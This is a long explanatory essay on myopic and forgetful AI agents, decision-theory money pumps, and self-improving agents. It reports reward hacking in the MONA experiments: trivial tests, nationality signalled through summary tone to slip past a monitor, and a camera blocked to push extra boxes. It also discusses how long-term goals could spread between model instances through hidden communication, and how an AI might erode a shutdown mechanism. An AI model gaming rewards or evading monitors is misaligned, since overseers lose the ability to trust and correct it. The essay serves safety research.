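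Training a model to predict text does not reward it for the effects of its predictions. This becomes less true when developers train models on text that earlier models wrote, and it is false in reinforcement learning, where a model's output affects what happens next. Even a model that ignores the effects of its predictions can write out an ambitious person's plans if that is how the text would continue, and a model may learn long-term aims that its training never rewarded.

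### Could a long-term goal spread through memory?

Developers usually run many instances of a model at once, and those instances may share notes, messages and code. Mallen, writing for Redwood Research in *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, argues that this sharing makes short-term motives unstable in AIs that mainly want to score well on their current task. If one instance starts to pursue a long-term goal, it has a reason to recruit others, since more workers would help it achieve almost any ambitious aim. An instance with a short-term goal has little reason to spread that goal, so the long-term goal is more likely to spread if the two compete for influence over later instances.

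Mallen suggests several ways the first long-term goal could arise. It might appear by chance, or an instance might get a task so large that it has to gain influence over its surroundings. An instance that has covered up a fault may need to hide the cover-up too, and so have more and more to lose if it is discovered. Or an instance that wants reward may realise that rewards have stopped because its training is over. It is unclear what it should then want, and thinking about this could lead it to almost any goal.

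A goal that arises very rarely could still matter, because it may need to arise only once. If one run in a million produces such a goal and the developers make ten million runs a day, it will appear about ten times a day. How far it spreads depends on how many other instances each affected instance converts. If the average is 0.8, each new case leads on average to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5 affected instances, counting the first, before the goal dies out. If the average is above 1, the goal can keep spreading until somebody stops it or there are no more instances to convert.

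Nobody has measured this number, and Mallen calls his analysis speculative. His nearest example is a period when the chatbot Grok often called itself "Mecha-Hitler" on the social network X. This trait began by accident and spread, but it was a way of talking, and Grok didn't need a plan to pass it on.

There are also reasons to expect the number to be low. Mallen himself points out that an instance that cares only about its own reward would report another instance if that earned it more. A note in a shared file has to change what its reader wants, which is harder than telling the reader something new. And a goal that spreads through readable notes leaves a record that developers can find. These obstacles would matter less if instances communicated in a form that people can't read, or if developers trained the model further on its own work, since a goal could then enter the weights that every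 instance shares.

Mallen therefore recommends limiting unreadable communication between instances and auditing a model's motives throughout its use, because the motives it had on release may not last. He also proposes a new kind of safety test, for spread, in which testers would control only a small fraction of an untrusted model's actions and try to cause a failure elsewhere. Testers usually assume instead that every action of such a model might be hostile. The new test could begin to provide evidence on spread, where so far there is only argument.

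### An agent in a sealed room

Some designs are meant to keep the horizon short by preventing anything outside the episode from affecting the agent's reward. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2020), Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter describe a "boxed myopic" agent that runs on a computer in a sealed room. A human operator sits with it and enters its rewards. The agent tries to maximise only the current episode's reward, and opening the door ends the episode. If it persuaded the operator to go out and do something for it, the results would come too late to affect that reward.

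Like Mentee, this agent leaves exploration to a person, and it asks that person to explore less and less often. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the person would. With a further assumption about what the agent comes to believe, they also prove that it eventually has no incentive to gain power outside the room.

Two models of the world may fit the agent's experience equally well. In one, the reward is whatever the operator types. In the other, it depends on something outside the room, such as what later happens to the computer's record of what the operator typed. An agent that believed the second model would have a reason to influence events outside the room. The designers therefore make the agent favour models that need less memory to run. The proof assumes that, if this preference is strong enough, the agent will favour a model that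 covers only the room over an equally accurate one that has to keep track of the outside world.

The guarantee applies only in the long run, so it doesn't protect people while the agent is still learning. The room also has to stay sealed during each episode, so the setup is better suited to answering questions than to delivering parcels.

### Long-term judgement from an overseer

MONA, the training method that Farquhar and colleagues developed at Google DeepMind, doesn't need a sealed room. Where an ordinary reinforcement-learning agent learns to maximise the total of its present and later rewards, a MONA agent learns to maximise

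immediate reward + approval

for one step at a time, where approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on.

Under MONA, the courier that lost 1 by tidying the depot and gained 5 the next day would learn to tidy if the overseer understood the benefit and added 5 in approval. Installing the routine that disguised spoiled goods lost the courier 20 immediately and brought savings later. An overseer who saw no use for the routine would add nothing, even without recognising it as fraud, so the courier would be left with −20 and wouldn't learn to install it.

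MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through a series of steps that its designers wouldn't want. In the first of three experiments, a language model from Google's Gemini family wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended only on whether they were valid and correct. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to make the tests trivial. For a sorting task, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and then submitted code that returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA earned less reward in training but wrote code that did better on a separate set of good tests.

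In the second experiment, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from its summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision and the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The reward was 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The ordinary model exceeded this limit by making the tone of its summaries more positive or negative depending on nationality, which a monitor almost never noticed. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, the ordinary model's decisions changed and the MONA model's did not.

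In the third experiment, Camera Dropbox, an agent on a small grid received 1 for each box it pushed into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it saw a box go in. The designers wanted one box in the hole. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA agent pushed in only one. Training with MONA also stopped an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time, so the method does more than keep agents from discovering the trick.

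In a fourth experiment, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried this but never settled on it, so the experiment could not test whether MONA prevents collusion.

### What MONA costs and where it fails

The approval has to come from a forecast, because approval based on actual results reintroduces the long horizon that MONA was meant to remove. If the overseer waited to see everything that happened and then worked out each step's contribution, MONA would be ordinary reinforcement learning. In one version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model learned to influence the frozen copy through the tone of its summaries, and nationality affected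 the decisions again.

Relying on forecasts reduces performance. A MONA agent would learn the best policy if its overseer could perfectly predict what that policy would gain from each action, but real overseers miss good plans as well as bad ones. The Go program AlphaGo once played a move that experts took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant, and Farquhar and colleagues doubt that MONA could have taught AlphaGo that move. They developed MONA for systems whose plans people will no longer be able to check, and don't recommend it for current systems, whose misbehaviour developers can probably still detect and correct.

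MONA doesn't prevent cheating in a single step, such as flattering a user or writing code that just lists the expected answers. It also removes an incentive without guaranteeing good behaviour. An agent could take the first step of a harmful plan because that step happened to be rewarded immediately, or it could have long-term aims from earlier training. Developers could also bring the incentive back by training several MONA couriers and keeping whichever earned the most over a year, which would add the outer loop that Krueger and colleagues warned about.

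*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) examines what happens when a trained model supplies the approval. Heath first confirmed the original difference between ordinary training and MONA using data that Farquhar and colleagues had released, without repeating their full training. In those data, a neural network trained the ordinary way cheated 91.5% of the time, while one trained with MONA never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

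Heath then replaced the perfect approval with two classifiers, one estimating the chance that an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other the chance that it would lead to cheating. In the best run, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. That run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original. The agent had barely learned to push the box, so it hadn't had much chance to learn to block the camera. We therefore don't know whether learned approval would still prevent cheating after full training.

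## Can an agent coherently ignore its past?

A short horizon makes an agent disregard part of its future. An agent could also disregard its past, which would stop it from continuing a failing plan because of what it had already spent, but might leave it repeating its mistakes. Whether this makes sense depends on whether the agent disregards what it has spent, what it has chosen, or what it has learned.

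### Money already spent

Suppose the courier has spent 80 on a depot that will be worth 50 when complete. If the remaining work costs 30, the courier should finish, because it gains 50 − 30 = 20 by doing so. If the remaining work costs 60, it should stop, because finishing would lose it another 10. Economists call the 80 a sunk cost, and including it changes neither comparison. If the remaining work costs 30, the courier loses 60 overall by finishing and 80 by stopping. If the remaining work costs 60, it loses 90 overall by finishing and 80 by stopping.

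The courier can ignore the 80 as a cost and still use it as evidence. If the builder promised the whole depot for 40, it has already cost twice that. When he now promises to finish for 30, the courier might reasonably expect to pay 60 and so abandon the work. The rewrite condition treated past losses the same way.

Past spending can also change future payments. If the contract makes the courier pay a penalty of 15 for stopping, it should finish even with 60 left to spend, since losing 10 is better than losing 15. The courier is still comparing future payments, so the 80 doesn't affect its choice.

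The philosopher Robert Nozick objected that a tendency to honour sunk costs can be useful. People who doubt that they will feel like going out on a cold evening can buy theatre tickets in advance, knowing that they will hate to waste them. But the tickets help only because these people expect their preferences to shift. An agent with a time-consistent objective does not have this problem, so it loses nothing by ignoring sunk costs.

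Designers can accidentally make an agent care about the past. The forum post *Continually-adjusted discounted preferences* considers an agent that discounts by 10% a year, with weights that extend into the past. After about 70 years, a result in the present counts for roughly 0.1% as much as the same result at the start. An agent that gives time travel a 0.1% chance of being possible might then put all its effort into travelling back. The post suggests cutting the weights off at the present. One commenter replies that the agent should consider how much an extra hour of research would raise the chance of discovering time travel, which is far less than 0.1%.

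### Money pumps

Ignoring past choices is more controversial, and the usual test is whether a trader could exploit an agent that does so. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic who prefers a full professorship at $5,000 (A) to an associate professorship at $5,500 (B), and B to an assistant professorship at $6,000 (C), but also prefers C to A because it pays so much more. He starts with contract A, and the dean charges him $20 per swap to trade A for C, then C for B, then B for A. He ends up with A again and is $60 poorer.

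An academic who knows the offers in advance can stop this pump by reasoning backwards. He sees that he would accept the last swap, so taking B at the second step would lead back to A, with less money. He prefers to keep C, so he stops there. He has paid $20 for a contract he prefers to the one he started with.

The dean can get round this by asking for money first. He announces three offers, which he will make in order until the academic accepts one:

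1. Keep A for a fee of $20.
2. Take B for nothing.
3. Take C for nothing.

If the academic refuses all three offers, he keeps A for free. But he foresees that he would accept the third, since he prefers C to A. At the second offer, he would therefore be choosing between B and C, and he would take B. So at the first, he is choosing between B and paying $20 for A. He prefers A even at that price, so he pays for something he could have had for free.

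*Money Pump with Foresight* describes another pump that works on agents who plan ahead, if the trader is persistent, and discusses whether being exploitable proves that an agent is irrational. The academic's case at least has an obvious repair, which is to remove the cycle.

### Preferences with gaps

An agent may also have no preference between two options without considering them equally good. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley imagines a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone who considered them equally good would take the egg if it came with an extra dollar, but someone who couldn't compare them might still have no preference, because a dollar is too little to decide between them. Decision theorists call this a preferential gap and say that such an agent's preferences are incomplete.

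Suppose the courier has a contract with a hospital (A) and can't compare it with a contract at a school (B). A trader offers to swap A for B. The courier's preferences don't rule this out, so it may accept. The trader then offers to swap B for A-minus, which is the hospital contract at 5 less. The courier can't compare these either, so it may accept again. It now has a contract it likes less than the one it started with.

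The courier could refuse either swap without going against its preferences, and if it refused the second, the trader would only have exchanged one contract for another. But nothing stops an agent that looks only at the two options in front of it from accepting both swaps.

Writers on AI safety have often claimed that a capable system will act as if it maximised expected utility, because others could exploit it if it didn't. Thornley replies that the theorems they cite don't establish this. A system with preferential gaps can't have a utility function, so the claim requires an argument that capable systems will have no gaps. Except for his argument against cyclic preferences, Gustafsson's arguments for the other conditions of expected utility theory also assume that there are no gaps. Thornley hopes to use gaps to build an AI that willingly shuts down when someone presses a button.

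### Filling the gaps

An agent can respond to the pump by completing its preferences. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue in *Why Not Subagents?* that an agent with gaps in its preferences has reason to do this, by rewriting itself if necessary. Wentworth had earlier defended the opposite view.

Their example is a committee of two people who must share a pizza and can each veto a change of topping. Both like sausage best and cheese least. John ranks the other toppings pepperoni, mushroom, anchovy, and David ranks them anchovy, pepperoni, mushroom. If they have mushroom, John vetoes a change to anchovy. If they have anchovy, David vetoes a change to pepperoni. They can therefore get stuck with mushroom, although both like pepperoni better.

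Before any offers arrive, John and David could sign a contract in which John gives up his veto on changing from mushroom to anchovy and David gives up his on changing from anchovy to pepperoni. To keep the deal fair, they can leave part of it to chance. Suppose John's concession would turn ten mushroom evenings a year into anchovy evenings, while David's would turn twenty anchovy evenings into pepperoni evenings. If David's concession takes effect with a probability of one half, they can expect as many anchovy evenings as before and ten pepperoni evenings in place of mushroom ones, so both of them gain.

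Wentworth and Lorell argue that a single agent with gaps in its preferences is in the same position. Whenever it prefers one option to another and can compare neither with a third, it can fill the gaps at random so that some probability moves from the worse option to the better one. It can keep improving this way until it has a utility function.

They present this as a sketch and point out its weaknesses. It is odd that the committee considers the future when it signs the contract but ignores it when it trades, though this would be less odd if a designer or a training process chose the preferences of a short-sighted agent. The members also have to agree on which offers are likely, although they might be able to settle a disagreement with bets or insurance.

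Thornley develops the first point in the discussion under the post. If an agent foresees the swap from anchovy to pepperoni, it can accept anchovy for that reason, without changing its preferences. If it doesn't foresee the swap, it won't know that it has missed anything, so it has no reason to change them. Wentworth replies that an agent may plan ahead and still not know which offers will come. Thornley answers that such an agent can treat anchovy as a lottery ticket. If there is a 50% chance of a later offer of pepperoni, which the agent would accept, then taking anchovy gives it an even chance of ending up with either.

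But Thornley concedes that an agent with gaps may have no reason to keep them. The courier that became a bottle collector would have acted against its present objective. A courier that came to prefer the hospital to the school would choose the hospital, which it already finds acceptable. The usual argument for goal preservation therefore doesn't apply to gaps. If Thornley's shutdown scheme depends on gaps, this is a serious weakness, because the AI might fill them without resisting the change or even noticing it.

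### Remembering what one turned down

The courier can also avoid the pump by remembering its earlier choices. Thornley suggests a rule that an agent never chooses an option it likes less than one it has already turned down. The courier turned down A when it swapped the hospital for the school, so the rule forbids A-minus and the courier keeps the school contract.

Thornley shows that the rule won't force the agent to act against its preferences if the agent knows which offers are coming, plans ahead and has transitive strict preferences, meaning that if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it also prefers X to Z. Suppose the agent turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule would force it to act against its preferences only by forbidding Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaving Z, which the agent likes less than Y. But then Z is also worse than X, and an agent that planned ahead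 would have taken X rather than be left with two worse options.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen proves similar results for a wider range of problems, including many with uncertain outcomes. The agent considers the plans that are still acceptable to it and rules out any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. This rule only breaks ties, so the agent never has to choose something it likes less.

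Petersen also asks whether the gaps in the agent's preferences would close as it made more choices. Suppose a mule can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water the same distance away. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up. But it could just as well have gone to the water, so it has followed a plan without acquiring a preference. If the agent meets options it had never considered, its earlier refusals can rule some of them out. Petersen shows that some gaps still remain, however many choices the agent faces.

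### Choosing only by what lies ahead

Under Thornley's rule, a rejected option still matters after it is gone. Many decision theorists object to this. The economist Peter Hammond based an account of rational choice on the principle that an agent should treat the rest of a decision problem as a new problem. Gustafsson accepts this principle. He regards the loss of the original hospital contract as a sunk cost because the contract is no longer available when the courier compares the school with A-minus.

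A courier that accepts this principle can still avoid the simple pump by refusing the first swap. If it gives up the hospital contract, it could end up with the school or A-minus. Neither is better than what it has, and one is worse. Gustafsson argues that a rational agent would refuse for this reason, even if it felt sure it would turn down the second swap.

He then constructs a pump that exploits this caution. The courier again starts with the hospital contract, and the trader announces four offers:

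| Offer | If the courier accepts | If the courier refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hospital at 5 less | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Hospital at 10 less | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | School at full pay | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | School at 5 less | Hospital at full pay |

At the fourth offer, the courier might choose either option, so refusing the third could leave it with the school at 5 less. It has no preference for the hospital that would make up for this risk, so at the third offer it would accept the school at full pay. At the second offer, it can't compare the school with the hospital at 10 less and might take either, so refusing the first could leave it with the hospital at 10 less. The cautious courier therefore accepts the first offer and loses 5, although it could have kept its contract by refusing all four.

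Thornley's rule defeats this pump too. Under the rule, a courier that had turned down the school at full pay wouldn't take it at 5 less, and one that had turned down the hospital at 5 less wouldn't take it at 10 less. So a courier that refuses the first offer will end up with one of the two contracts at full pay, and it has no reason to pay the 5.

Gustafsson finds it hard to see why breaking such a rule at the last step would be irrational, when neither option there is better than the other. He also doubts that a rule about whole sequences can guide an agent that does nothing wrong at any single step. These are reasonable objections to calling the rule a requirement of rationality. But Thornley's claim is about what capable AI systems might do, and a system could follow the rule because its designers built it to.

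Mark Machina, another economist, argued that the past sometimes does matter. A mother has one treat, two children and no favourite, so she tosses a coin, and Abigail wins. If the mother ignored the toss, she would be back where she started and would want to toss again. Gustafsson answers that winning the treat fairly is a different outcome from simply receiving it, so the mother still chooses by what lies ahead. This preserves the principle, but only by including history in the description of the outcomes. An agent could do the same and count "being the victim of a money pump" as a bad outcome. Gustafsson rejects this move by arguing that it is irrational to care about that for its own sake, which is a claim about values and not just about consistency.

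### Sticking to a plan

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice, in which an agent makes a plan and then keeps to it, even where it would otherwise have chosen differently. A resolute academic would decide to refuse all three of the dean's offers, and would keep contract A. Gustafsson argues that this sounds better than it is. He separates six versions, which differ in what happens when the academic reaches the third offer and could have C:

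| Version | Why the academic refuses C | Gustafsson's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Counter-preferential | He follows the plan although he prefers C | He acts against his own preference |
| Revision | Making the plan changed his preferences | If he had to change them, they were faulty |
| Constraint | Making the plan left him unable to accept | The original problem didn't include that option |
| Second-order | A wish to be steadfast outweighs his wish for C | That wish belongs with his ordinary preferences |
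| Fine-grained | He counts breaking a plan as part of the outcome | An old plan is no reason in itself |
| Conservative | He doesn't, because he follows a plan only if he has no preference for leaving it | Leaving it isn't irrational when he has no preference either way |

For an AI that can edit its own code, the revision and constraint versions are forms of self-modification. Gustafsson says the dean could make it too expensive for the academic to change himself in these ways. But an agent that can rewrite itself for less than $20 won't pay the dean $20, so the cost of a rewrite limits what a trader can extract. Gustafsson also says that an agent that has to replace its preferences to avoid a loss has conceded that something was wrong with them, and that point still stands.

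*Advice for the Steady* (Thoma, 2017) argues that the core requirements of standard decision theory can be justified as a means to an agent's ends only if the agent wants its choices to follow a stable pattern over time and across contexts. Developers usually want this stability from an AI, but that doesn't mean the AI will want it.

Resolute choice can help even an agent with perfectly good preferences. Suppose someone offers the courier 1, then another 1, and so on without end. The courier keeps what it has if it stops, but if it never stops, it must return everything and pay 1 more. At every step, accepting one more offer and then stopping is better than stopping now. A resolute courier could decide in advance to stop after a million offers and leave with a million, whereas a courier that ignored its earlier plan would have no reason to stop there.

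Gustafsson shows that rationality can't require an agent to accept every offer, because an agent that expected to do so would foresee the loss and refuse the first. He tentatively suggests walking away at the start with nothing. The courier would then give up a sure gain, but Gustafsson doesn't count this as exploitation. No real series of offers is endless, so the example matters more for the principle than for practice. If the courier knew which offer was the last and simply wanted more money, it would accept all the others and refuse that one.

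### Each moment on its own

Another reply to money pumps is that nobody is at fault for the loss. Hedden argues in *Time-Slice Rationality* that, for judging rationality, an agent's relation to itself tomorrow is much like the relation between two people. In *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, Lenman sets out two central claims. The first is that all requirements of rationality apply to an agent at a single time. The second is that an agent should treat its beliefs about its own attitudes at other times as it treats its beliefs about other people's attitudes.

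On this view, the courier that gave up the hospital contract and the courier that later accepted A-minus are like two people who each made an acceptable choice but together got a poor result. In *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, Hedden (2012) rejects money-pump arguments because they base conclusions about preferences on what rational agents would do over time. He thinks a theory of rationality should assess decisions rather than the actions that follow from them.

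Conditionalization, the usual rule for learning, requires an agent's new beliefs to fit its old ones together with what it has observed. Hedden rejects this as a basic requirement. On his view, what the courier should believe depends on the evidence it has now, which includes its records and apparent memories. After the closure, the courier raised its estimate of the risk from 5% to 20%. If the record of the closure vanished overnight, the courier could rationally go back to 5%, and it would probably take the bridge.

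*If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* defines the disputed kind of requirement as one that an agent can break without breaking any requirement that applies at a single time. Abelard Podgorski, in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, defends such requirements by arguing that they govern processes, such as a chain of reasoning that takes several minutes. Hedden replies in *Mental Processes and Synchronicity* that there may be rules for processes, but that they are compatible with his view if they derive from rules for single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one further requirement, that an agent fill in the details of its partial plans. For example, a courier that had decided to visit the hospital would at some point have to choose a road.

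This dispute is mostly about what to call irrational. Even if neither of the two couriers made a mistake, the owner who pays for both is 5 worse off. A designer can therefore accept Hedden's view and still have good reason to build a system that keeps records and sticks to its plans.

### The absent-minded driver

Economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a puzzle in the 1990s that shows how much forgetting can lower a decision-maker's payoff. A driver on a motorway will pass two exits that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

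With a memory, he would pass the first exit and leave at the second, for 4. Without one, he has to treat both exits alike. If he always leaves, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. He can do better by choosing at random. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his plan is worth

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

This is highest, at 4/3, when p is 2/3. The driver would therefore pay up to 4 − 4/3 = 8/3 for a way to mark the first exit as he passed it.

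The driver seems to have reason to abandon this plan as soon as he reaches an exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second two times in three, so the chance that he is now at the first is 1 ÷ (1 + 2/3) = 3/5. If he recalculates the best p with these odds, he gets 1/3. But always continuing with probability 1/3 gives him an average payoff of only 1, so recalculating makes him worse off.

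Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied that the driver can choose only at the exit in front of him, whereas the recalculation assumes he can choose for both exits at once. If he leaves now, he expects 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6. If he continues now and would keep to the plan at the other exit, he expects 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, or 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6. The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Schwarz defends CDT in a similar way in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* and mentions this puzzle there as a case where plans and actions may differ because beliefs change in strange ways.

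A forgetful agent can therefore be perfectly coherent. It chooses the best plan it can carry out given its forgetfulness, though it gets a third of what it could have had if it remembered.

### Counterfactual mugging

An agent can also keep its memories but decline to use them when it judges its policies. Vladimir Nesov described the standard example, counterfactual mugging, in 2009. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she gives the agent $10,000, but only if she predicts that the agent would have paid her $100 on tails. If it lands tails, she explains all this and asks for the $100. The agent sees that the coin landed tails.

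Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing is worth $0. After the toss, paying only loses $100. An agent that updates its beliefs and then picks the best act will refuse, whether it follows causal or evidential decision theory, because it knows it can't get the $10,000.

An agent that uses updateless decision theory pays, because it still ranks its policies by the beliefs it had at the start. It hasn't forgotten that the coin landed tails, and it needs to know this because its policy is to pay only in that case. It uses its observations to work out which part of the policy to follow, but not to reconsider which policy is best.

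In most problems, an updateless agent acts the same way as one that updates. An updateless courier still takes the detour when a road closes, because its best policy from the start included doing so. The two agents differ only when the payoff in one situation depends on what the agent would do in another, as it does when a predictor is involved.

Petersen describes updatelessness as an informal version of resolute choice. However, a resolute agent keeps to a plan it actually made. An updateless agent pays the $100 even if it first hears of the game after the coin lands, because it acts on the plan it would have made.

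### Objections to updateless choice

The most common objection is that the agent throws away $100 for the sake of a situation it knows isn't real. Defenders compare the payment to an insurance premium, which is still worth paying in years without a fire. But people buy insurance before they know whether there will be a fire, whereas this agent pays after it knows the outcome.

An agent that updates can get much of the benefit of being updateless by rewriting itself before the predictor tosses the coin, as the Newcomb agent did at 7 a.m. It has no reason to do this once it has seen the coin land tails. So the dispute over counterfactual mugging is about games the agent did not expect, and an agent that lost $100 in one such game would gain nothing by having been updateless in that game.

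Updateless choice also depends heavily on the agent's starting beliefs. Suppose the agent starts out thinking it is equally likely to meet the predictor or a rival who gives $5,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay the predictor. A policy of paying would be worth ½ × $4,950 = $2,475, and a policy of refusing would be worth ½ × $5,000 = $2,500. The agent would therefore refuse to pay the predictor, even after learning that the rival doesn't exist. An updateless agent may keep acting on a foolish starting belief that an updating agent could correct.

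The problem is worse if the predictor replaces the coin flip with a mathematical fact, such as whether the millionth digit of π is even (heads) or odd (tails). An agent that hasn't worked out the digit may consider both results equally likely and favour paying. Once it has worked out that the digit is odd, it has to decide whether to rank policies as if it hadn't. If it must ignore even its own arithmetic, it isn't clear how much of its reasoning it may use to choose a policy, and theorists haven't agreed on an answer.

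Choosing a whole policy also takes far more computation than choosing an act. An agent that will make ten yes-or-no observations could end up with any of 2^10 = 1,024 records. If it then chooses between two acts, it has 2^1,024 policies to compare, or about 10^308. An agent that waits for its observations compares only two acts. Any practical agent that chooses whole policies would have to approximate the comparison, and so could misjudge them.

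Finally, ignoring what one learns about other agents can be dangerous when those agents do the same. Suppose two updateless agents must agree on how to split $10, and each decides at the start to insist on $9, expecting the other to give way. When each learns that the other is also insisting on $9, neither changes its demand, and both get nothing.

A courier that has just lost 100 at a closed bridge can ignore that loss without losing anything more. It can also ignore the routes it has turned down, as long as it can rank all its options and its preferences don't shift. But if it ignores the closure, it will go back to a bridge that is worth −12 a day.

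## What do current AI systems do after costly mistakes?

A language model with frozen weights and no record of earlier tasks can repeat a mistake whenever the same task comes up. Developers deal with this by building agents, which combine a model with files, tools and ordinary program code. Four parts of such an agent can change after a mistake, but the agent seldom decides whether to keep a change.

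| Part | Typical change | What decides whether it stays |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | A lesson from an earlier task | Usually a program that stores every lesson, sometimes a person |
| Prompts and tools | A new script, or a new order of steps | The agent during a task, or a search program that compares scores |
| Code around the model | A better way to edit files or check work | Test scores and a selection rule that the designers wrote |
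| Model weights | Further training on text the model wrote | A training program that the designers wrote |

Agents have the most freedom to change their tools. The 2026 survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* describes Live-SWE-Agent as the first software agent that can keep changing its own tools while it works. People can also keep control of what an agent learns. The robot system in *Teach and Grow* (2026) stores a readable explanation of each failure, so its operators can correct an overly broad rule or forbid a particular way of recovering from an error.

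### Lessons stored from failure

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, is an early example of learning from stored lessons. It saved a model's written reflections on its attempts and gave them to the model on later attempts. Several memory systems that followed kept only what had worked. *ReasoningBank* (2025) describes a system that also learns from failed runs. It scored 46.5 when it learned from successes alone and 49.7 when it learned from failures too. A second model judges whether each run succeeded, so the system doesn't need the right answers.

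The designers tell the model to look for these lessons. *Auto-Dreamer* (2026) reprints the prompt that ReasoningBank uses after a failure, which tells the model to work out why the run failed and then write at most three lessons that would help with similar tasks. The model writes the lessons, but the rule for turning a failure into lessons never changes. If that rule counts as part of the agent, the agent is following a fixed policy over a longer history, as the Q-learning courier did.

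Stored lessons can also make an agent worse. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, tested several kinds of memory on eight sets of tasks, including household chores in a text-based world, crafting in Minecraft and customer service. DeepSeek V4 Flash, the model used for all the tasks, averaged 79.5 points out of 100 without memory. Three existing kinds of memory, including ReasoningBank's, raised the average only to between 80.3 and 81.7.

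These small gains are the new successes minus the new failures. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the tasks it had usually solved before, because its behaviour varies from run to run. With existing kinds of memory, it failed such tasks about as often or more.

To find the causes, the researchers collected 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task that it had solved three times out of three without memory. They had another model compare each failed run with a successful one. It traced 184 of the failures, or 52%, to a lesson the agent had followed:

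- in 70 cases the lesson was wrong
- in 41 it was sound but didn't apply to the task
- in 45 the agent misused a sound lesson
- in 28 the agent followed one lesson when the memory held a better one

In one of these cases, the agent had to examine an object under a lamp. According to a stored rule, the task was over once the object was next to the lit lamp. The agent followed the rule and failed, although the rule contradicted the record of the run it came from.

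Such errors are hard to avoid because a run is usually labeled only as a success or a failure, so the model has to guess which of its many actions caused the result. The courier had the same difficulty when it tried to estimate from one loss how often the trouble would recur and how much a new procedure would save.

Lee and colleagues' own system, WikiTrace, links each lesson to the full record of the run it came from. The agent can check a lesson against that record before relying on it, and is prompted to do so if the lesson came from a failure or conflicts with another. WikiTrace averaged 90.2, compared with 87.0 for an agent that had the same lessons without the records. It failed 4.5% of the tasks that the agent usually solved without memory, compared with 6.5% for the lessons-only agent. In the text-based worlds, the agent looked up the records in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on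 hard ones.

The comparison with the older systems may be less fair. Lee and colleagues adapted them to a test in which the memory stays fixed, which could put a system designed to keep learning at a disadvantage. The comparison between lessons with and without records doesn't have this problem. It suggests that an agent learns more from a failure if it keeps the evidence as well as the conclusion.

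### Agents that edit their own code

A coding agent can repair a fault in its own program much as it repairs other software. According to *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026), the Self-Improving Coding Agent raised its score from 17% to 53% on a random sample of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems that people have confirmed are solvable.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a system that produces a whole family of such agents. It replaces the proof that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests, and each round has five steps:

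1. A fixed program picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring.
2. That agent reads the logs of its own test runs and proposes one change.
3. It writes the change into a copy of its own code.
4. The program tests the new agent on ten tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. The new agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

After 80 rounds over about two weeks, the best agent solved 50% of the SWE-bench problems in the test, up from 20%. In a separate run, the score on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The underlying language models stayed the same. The gains came from better tools and working methods, such as replacing a few lines of a file instead of rewriting all of it, or making several attempts and having a model choose the best.

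Zhang and colleagues also found that the improvements carried over to other models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19.0% of the SWE-bench problems and the best evolved agent solved 59.5%.

In the fifth step, the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps variants that perform worse, because a later edit may build on them. The line of descent that led to its best SWE-bench agent included two drops in score. In the theory of self-modification, by contrast, what Everitt and colleagues call a realistic agent would not install a successor that it expected to do worse. The theory leaves the choice of successor to the agent's own objective, but the Darwin Gödel Machine's search program selects which variants produce others.

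### Comparing failures, and editing the editor

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mendel Gödel Machine* that a single failure is poor evidence of what is wrong with an agent, since the cause may be peculiar to that task. To guide edits, their system sometimes gives the agent two of its own runs on different tasks, to reveal a recurring weakness. At other times it gives the agent another agent's run on the same task, which can show what it should have done differently.

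Liu and colleagues compared this method with the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a successor of the Darwin Gödel Machine that chooses which agents to develop by how well their descendants perform. Both systems started from the same agents, used the same open-weight model and were limited to 200 test runs each.

| Test | Starting agent | Huxley-Gödel Machine | Mendel Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|---|
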